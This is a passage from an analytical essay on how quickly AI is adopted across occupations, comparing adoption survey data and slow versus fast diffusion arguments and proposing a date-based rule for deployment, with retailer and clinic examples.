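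The cost of checking the agent's work matters as much as its success rate. If checking cost $250 instead of $100, the client would still lose money by using the agent at a 41.3% success rate. In medicine and law, where a mistake can be hard to spot and very expensive, good benchmark scores can improve a lot before buyers change what they do.

### How well capability predicts who uses AI

Researchers have tried to predict AI's effects with exposure scores, which rate how much of each occupation's work the technology could affect. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these scores and concluded that they measure whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how quickly it happens.

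The scores can now be tested against actual use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 US workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score used.

A common exposure measure was far off for some occupations. It predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did. Equitable Growth suggests that occupations that work mainly with sensitive records adopt AI less than predicted. Special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry workers (49%) used AI at about twice the predicted rate, perhaps because they have more freedom to decide how they work. Each of these rates may come from few respondents, so the general pattern is more reliable than the figure for any single occupation.

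Occupation also poorly predicts whether someone uses AI. None of the detailed tasks in the survey had an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% had a rate above 50%. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer applied it to more of their tasks. If learning is the main limit, people will use AI for more of their work even without further technical progress.

The same technology can spread very differently in coding and medicine. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Programmers have adopted AI at a similar pace, and about 80% use it at work. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, undo a mistake, and often start using AI without asking permission.

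Only 10.4% of licensed practical nurses use AI at work. Much of their work is physical, but AI use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments, which mainly requires information and judgement. Equitable Growth attributes this to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Health care businesses as a whole are slightly more likely than other firms to use AI, with 27.6% using it in October 2026. They seem willing to buy the software but slower to use it for clinical work.

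### The argument for slow diffusion and the argument for fast

The best-known case for expecting long lags is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve very quickly, but people and organisations have to change before a product makes much difference, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades.

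Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until owners reorganised the factory floor and the work, which took about forty years. They also argue that safety concerns slow adoption where errors could do serious harm, and that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, since a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

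People who expect AI to spread quickly emphasise how little new infrastructure it needs. A chatbot runs on computers and networks that offices already have, whereas a driverless metro requires platform doors and new signals. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI reached in two years an adoption rate that the internet took about five years to reach. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI adoption, but Bengio and colleagues also find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

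A more ambitious version of the fast view is that AI will carry out its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might work out how to use a new technology, as skilled workers did in the past. An agent could read a company's old documentation, connect its databases, test the result and train the staff. The record of trains and airliners doesn't test this idea, because no signalling system could install itself in a tunnel.

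Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the adoption figures by pointing out how little people use AI once they have it. That reply still has some force two years after the earliest figures they discuss. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopting firms changed nothing about their business to use AI. These firms adopted AI quickly because they attempted very little with it, and they have yet to go through the reorganisation that took factories forty years.

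People who expect AI to be deployed quickly can reply that any technology growing by a steady percentage looks small at first. They can also argue that new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start instead of converting old workflows, just as a city building its first metro has no old lines to convert.

One objection to the idea that AI will handle its own adoption is that much of the remaining work requires authority rather than intelligence. An agent can draft a new procedure, but a manager has to impose it. Some faults also appear only after months of real use. Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depended on giving the model the right information, and that some firms might first need expensive changes to their data. Much of that information may exist only in employees' heads. An agent could interview them, but employees who expect to lose their jobs may be reluctant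 to share what they know.

The evidence so far favours the fast view on how many people try AI and the slow view on how much work it takes over. Measuring how long firms take to go from signing a contract to routine use would help distinguish the two views. If that time shrinks as models improve, AI is probably doing part of the work of adoption, but if it stays the same while benchmark scores climb, the slow view is right about the bottleneck.

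### Which transport constraints carry over

Office work, medicine, law, and AI research inside the companies that build the models face different subsets of the obstacles that delayed the automation of trains and airliners. The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

| Constraint | Office work | Medicine | Law | AI research inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New infrastructure | Little | Links to records and devices | Little | Computing capacity |
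| Long-lived equipment | Some very old software | Record systems that last for years | Little | Very little |
| Approval from outside | Rarely | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Liability | Usually modest | High | High | Mostly the laboratory's own risk |
| Who can refuse | Managers, some unions | Regulators, hospitals, professional bodies | Courts, bar associations | The company's leaders |
| Whether the payer keeps the gains | Usually | Often not | Not if the firm bills by the hour | Yes |

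Offices mostly lack these physical constraints. They have no platforms to rebuild, and a supplier can update its software for every customer overnight. They therefore avoid what most delayed automation in the London Underground, and much of the wait for old equipment to be replaced in Paris. Contracts and old databases cause delays instead, but these usually last for years rather than decades.

Liability may affect when AI is deployed in fields such as medicine more than it did in transport, where it never clearly determined the timing. Waymo could accept responsibility for its cars because it controlled the whole service. When a doctor uses software from an outside supplier, the doctor or the hospital may be liable for an error that neither made.

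Licensing could preserve jobs even after AI does most of the work. US states restrict the practice of law to licensed people, so software might draft an entire contract while a lawyer still has to take responsibility for it. Similarly, automatic landing didn't remove either pilot from the cockpit. Unlike a pilot, though, a lawyer who only reviews drafts can handle many more of them, so a firm could need fewer lawyers without breaking any rule.

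AI adoption, like automation on European main-line railways, is also harder when the gains are split between different parties. A hospital that buys diagnostic software may find that the insurer gets most of the savings, and a law firm that charges by the hour earns less when its work takes less time. Clients can change the law firm's incentive by insisting on fixed fees.

AI research inside a laboratory faces the fewest of these constraints. The company owns the models, code and computers, and it keeps the gains, as Rio Tinto did with its private railway. It can use a new model internally before selling it. The main limits are computing capacity, the time people need to check results, and the company's own security rules. AI could therefore take over much of this research while still doing little of the work elsewhere, so its adoption in laboratories is a poor guide to when hospitals or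 law firms will adopt it.

### Why researchers gave dates 69 years apart

Surveys of AI researchers seem to forecast the deployment lag directly. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports both figures.

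Both survey questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The second defined full automation as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had put them to work. This wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability.

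The two questions are therefore nearly the same. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. A consistent respondent would give similar dates for both, so the 69-year gap between the answers can't be a measure of deployment lag.

Wording probably accounts for most of the gap, though nobody has shown how much. The survey tested one difference in wording by asking some respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues say that framing effects of this kind move the dates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. The other 54 to 59 years must come from how people respond to "tasks" and "occupations". The word "occupation" may remind them of parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out, or lead them to think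 about adoption despite the instruction not to.

The later date, for full automation, is also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, its median moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116, while the median for all tasks moved 13 years. Both surveys predate the progress of the past three years. Forecasters would do better to estimate the lag for a particular task.

### The requirements for deployment

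Five requirements usually have to be met before a system takes over a task at a given workplace.

- **Performance.** The system does the task to the standard that the buyer or regulator needs. The buyer's own past cases are a better test than a general benchmark.
- **Payback.** The savings cover the cost of installing, checking and running the system soon enough to satisfy the buyer.
- **Approval.** Whoever must certify the system has done so. In a lightly regulated business, this may mean only the company's own security and privacy checks.
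- **Consent.** Anyone who can block the change has agreed or lost the power to refuse. This could be a union with a contract clause, a professional body or a legislature.
- **Replacement.** The existing contract, software or equipment is due for renewal, so the buyer doesn't have to pay for it twice.

Approval normally follows performance, because a regulator needs a working system to assess. Payback and consent can progress in parallel with both. A union can negotiate, or a legislature can change the law, while engineers are still improving the system. Replacement follows its own calendar, but a buyer can use a renewal date only if everything else is ready by then. This gives a simple rule:

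ready date = the latest of (performance date + approval time), payback date and consent date

deployment date = the first renewal date on or after the ready date

Companies also have work to do after they decide to buy. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, lists six steps: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's systems, arranging oversight, redesigning the work, getting staff to use it, and obtaining a measurable benefit. Costa is a consultant, and the failure rates in the paper are illustrative, but failures do compound across steps. If 60% of projects passed each step, fewer than 5% would pass all six.

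Even when a system would pay for itself, a buyer may reasonably turn it down to wait for a better one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this choice. As an illustration, suppose software costs $120,000 to install and would save $100,000 this year. Next year's version would save $200,000, but software installed now would capture only a fifth of that improvement and save $120,000 next year. Over the two years, buying now gains $100,000 and waiting gains $80,000, so in this case the company buys now.

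If next year's version is expected to save $300,000 instead, the company gains $120,000 by buying now and $180,000 by waiting, so faster progress has made it better to wait. Buying now becomes better again if the company can easily swap in new models. If it captures four-fifths of the improvement that way, it gains $240,000 by buying now. A small pilot can also be worthwhile while the company waits, if it teaches the company something it will need later.

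### A retailer's enquiries and a clinic's prescriptions

The rule gives very different results for a lightly regulated task and a licensed one. In the table, a retailer wants AI to answer routine customer enquiries, and a clinic wants it to renew repeat prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. Every date is illustrative. The "early" columns show what happens if the technology performs well enough in 2027 instead of 2030.

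| Requirement | Retailer | Retailer, early | Clinic | Clinic, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2030 | 2027 | 2030 | 2027 |
| Approval | 2031, after one year of internal checks | 2028 | 2033, after three years of trials and review | 2030 |
| Payback | 2027 | 2027 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Consent | 2028, from managers | 2028 | 2034, through a change in the law | 2034 |
| Renewal dates | Every year | Every year | 2030, 2035, 2040 | 2030, 2035, 2040 |
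| **Deployment** | **2031** | **2028** | **2035** | **2035** |

For the retailer, adequate performance is the last condition to be met. If the technology performs well enough three years early, deployment also happens three years early. A fourth year would not bring deployment any further forward, because managers won't agree until 2028.

The same advance does not speed up deployment at the clinic. Approval comes in 2030 instead of 2033, but the law still requires a doctor until 2034, and the clinic then takes a year to replace its record system. For deployment to happen earlier, supporters would have to change the law sooner.

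Renewal dates can also cause a technical advance to speed up deployment by more years than it speeds up readiness. Suppose the law changes in 2029. Without the advance, the clinic is ready in 2033 and waits until the 2035 renewal. With it, the clinic is ready three years earlier, in time for the 2030 renewal, and deployment happens five years earlier.

The clinic can benefit before prescribing is fully automated. If AI prepares each renewal for a doctor to sign, the law may not need to change, and the software could arrive several years sooner. It would save some time on each prescription, but the clinic would still need the doctor. Anyone forecasting "AI prescribing" therefore has to specify which version they mean, just as anyone forecasting automatic trains has to specify the grade of automation.

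### From dates to probabilities and shares

Forecasting a single date makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose approval, payback and consent each have a 50% chance of being in place by 2031. If they are independent, the chance that all three are in place by then is 12.5%. A forecaster who predicted that all three would be in place by 2031, because that was the median date for each, would probably be too early.

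The requirements are rarely fully independent. Good trial results might persuade a regulator, a legislature and a finance director at about the same time, which would raise the combined chance above 12.5%, though it could not exceed 50%. A scandal involving one company's system could delay several requirements at once.

Forecasting deployment across a whole trade requires repeating the exercise for different kinds of workplace and weighting each by its share of the work. Suppose online retailers receive 30% of all routine enquiries and have the same dates as the retailer in the table. Large chains receive 50% but are committed to contracts with outside call centres until 2033. Small shops receive the remaining 20%, and AI won't save them money until 2035.

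On the original dates, AI would handle 30% of enquiries from 2031, 80% from 2033 and all of them from 2035. If the technology arrived three years early, AI would handle 30% from 2028, but the chains and small shops would still adopt it on their original dates. AI would therefore handle a quarter of enquiries three years sooner, but it would still not handle half of them until 2033.
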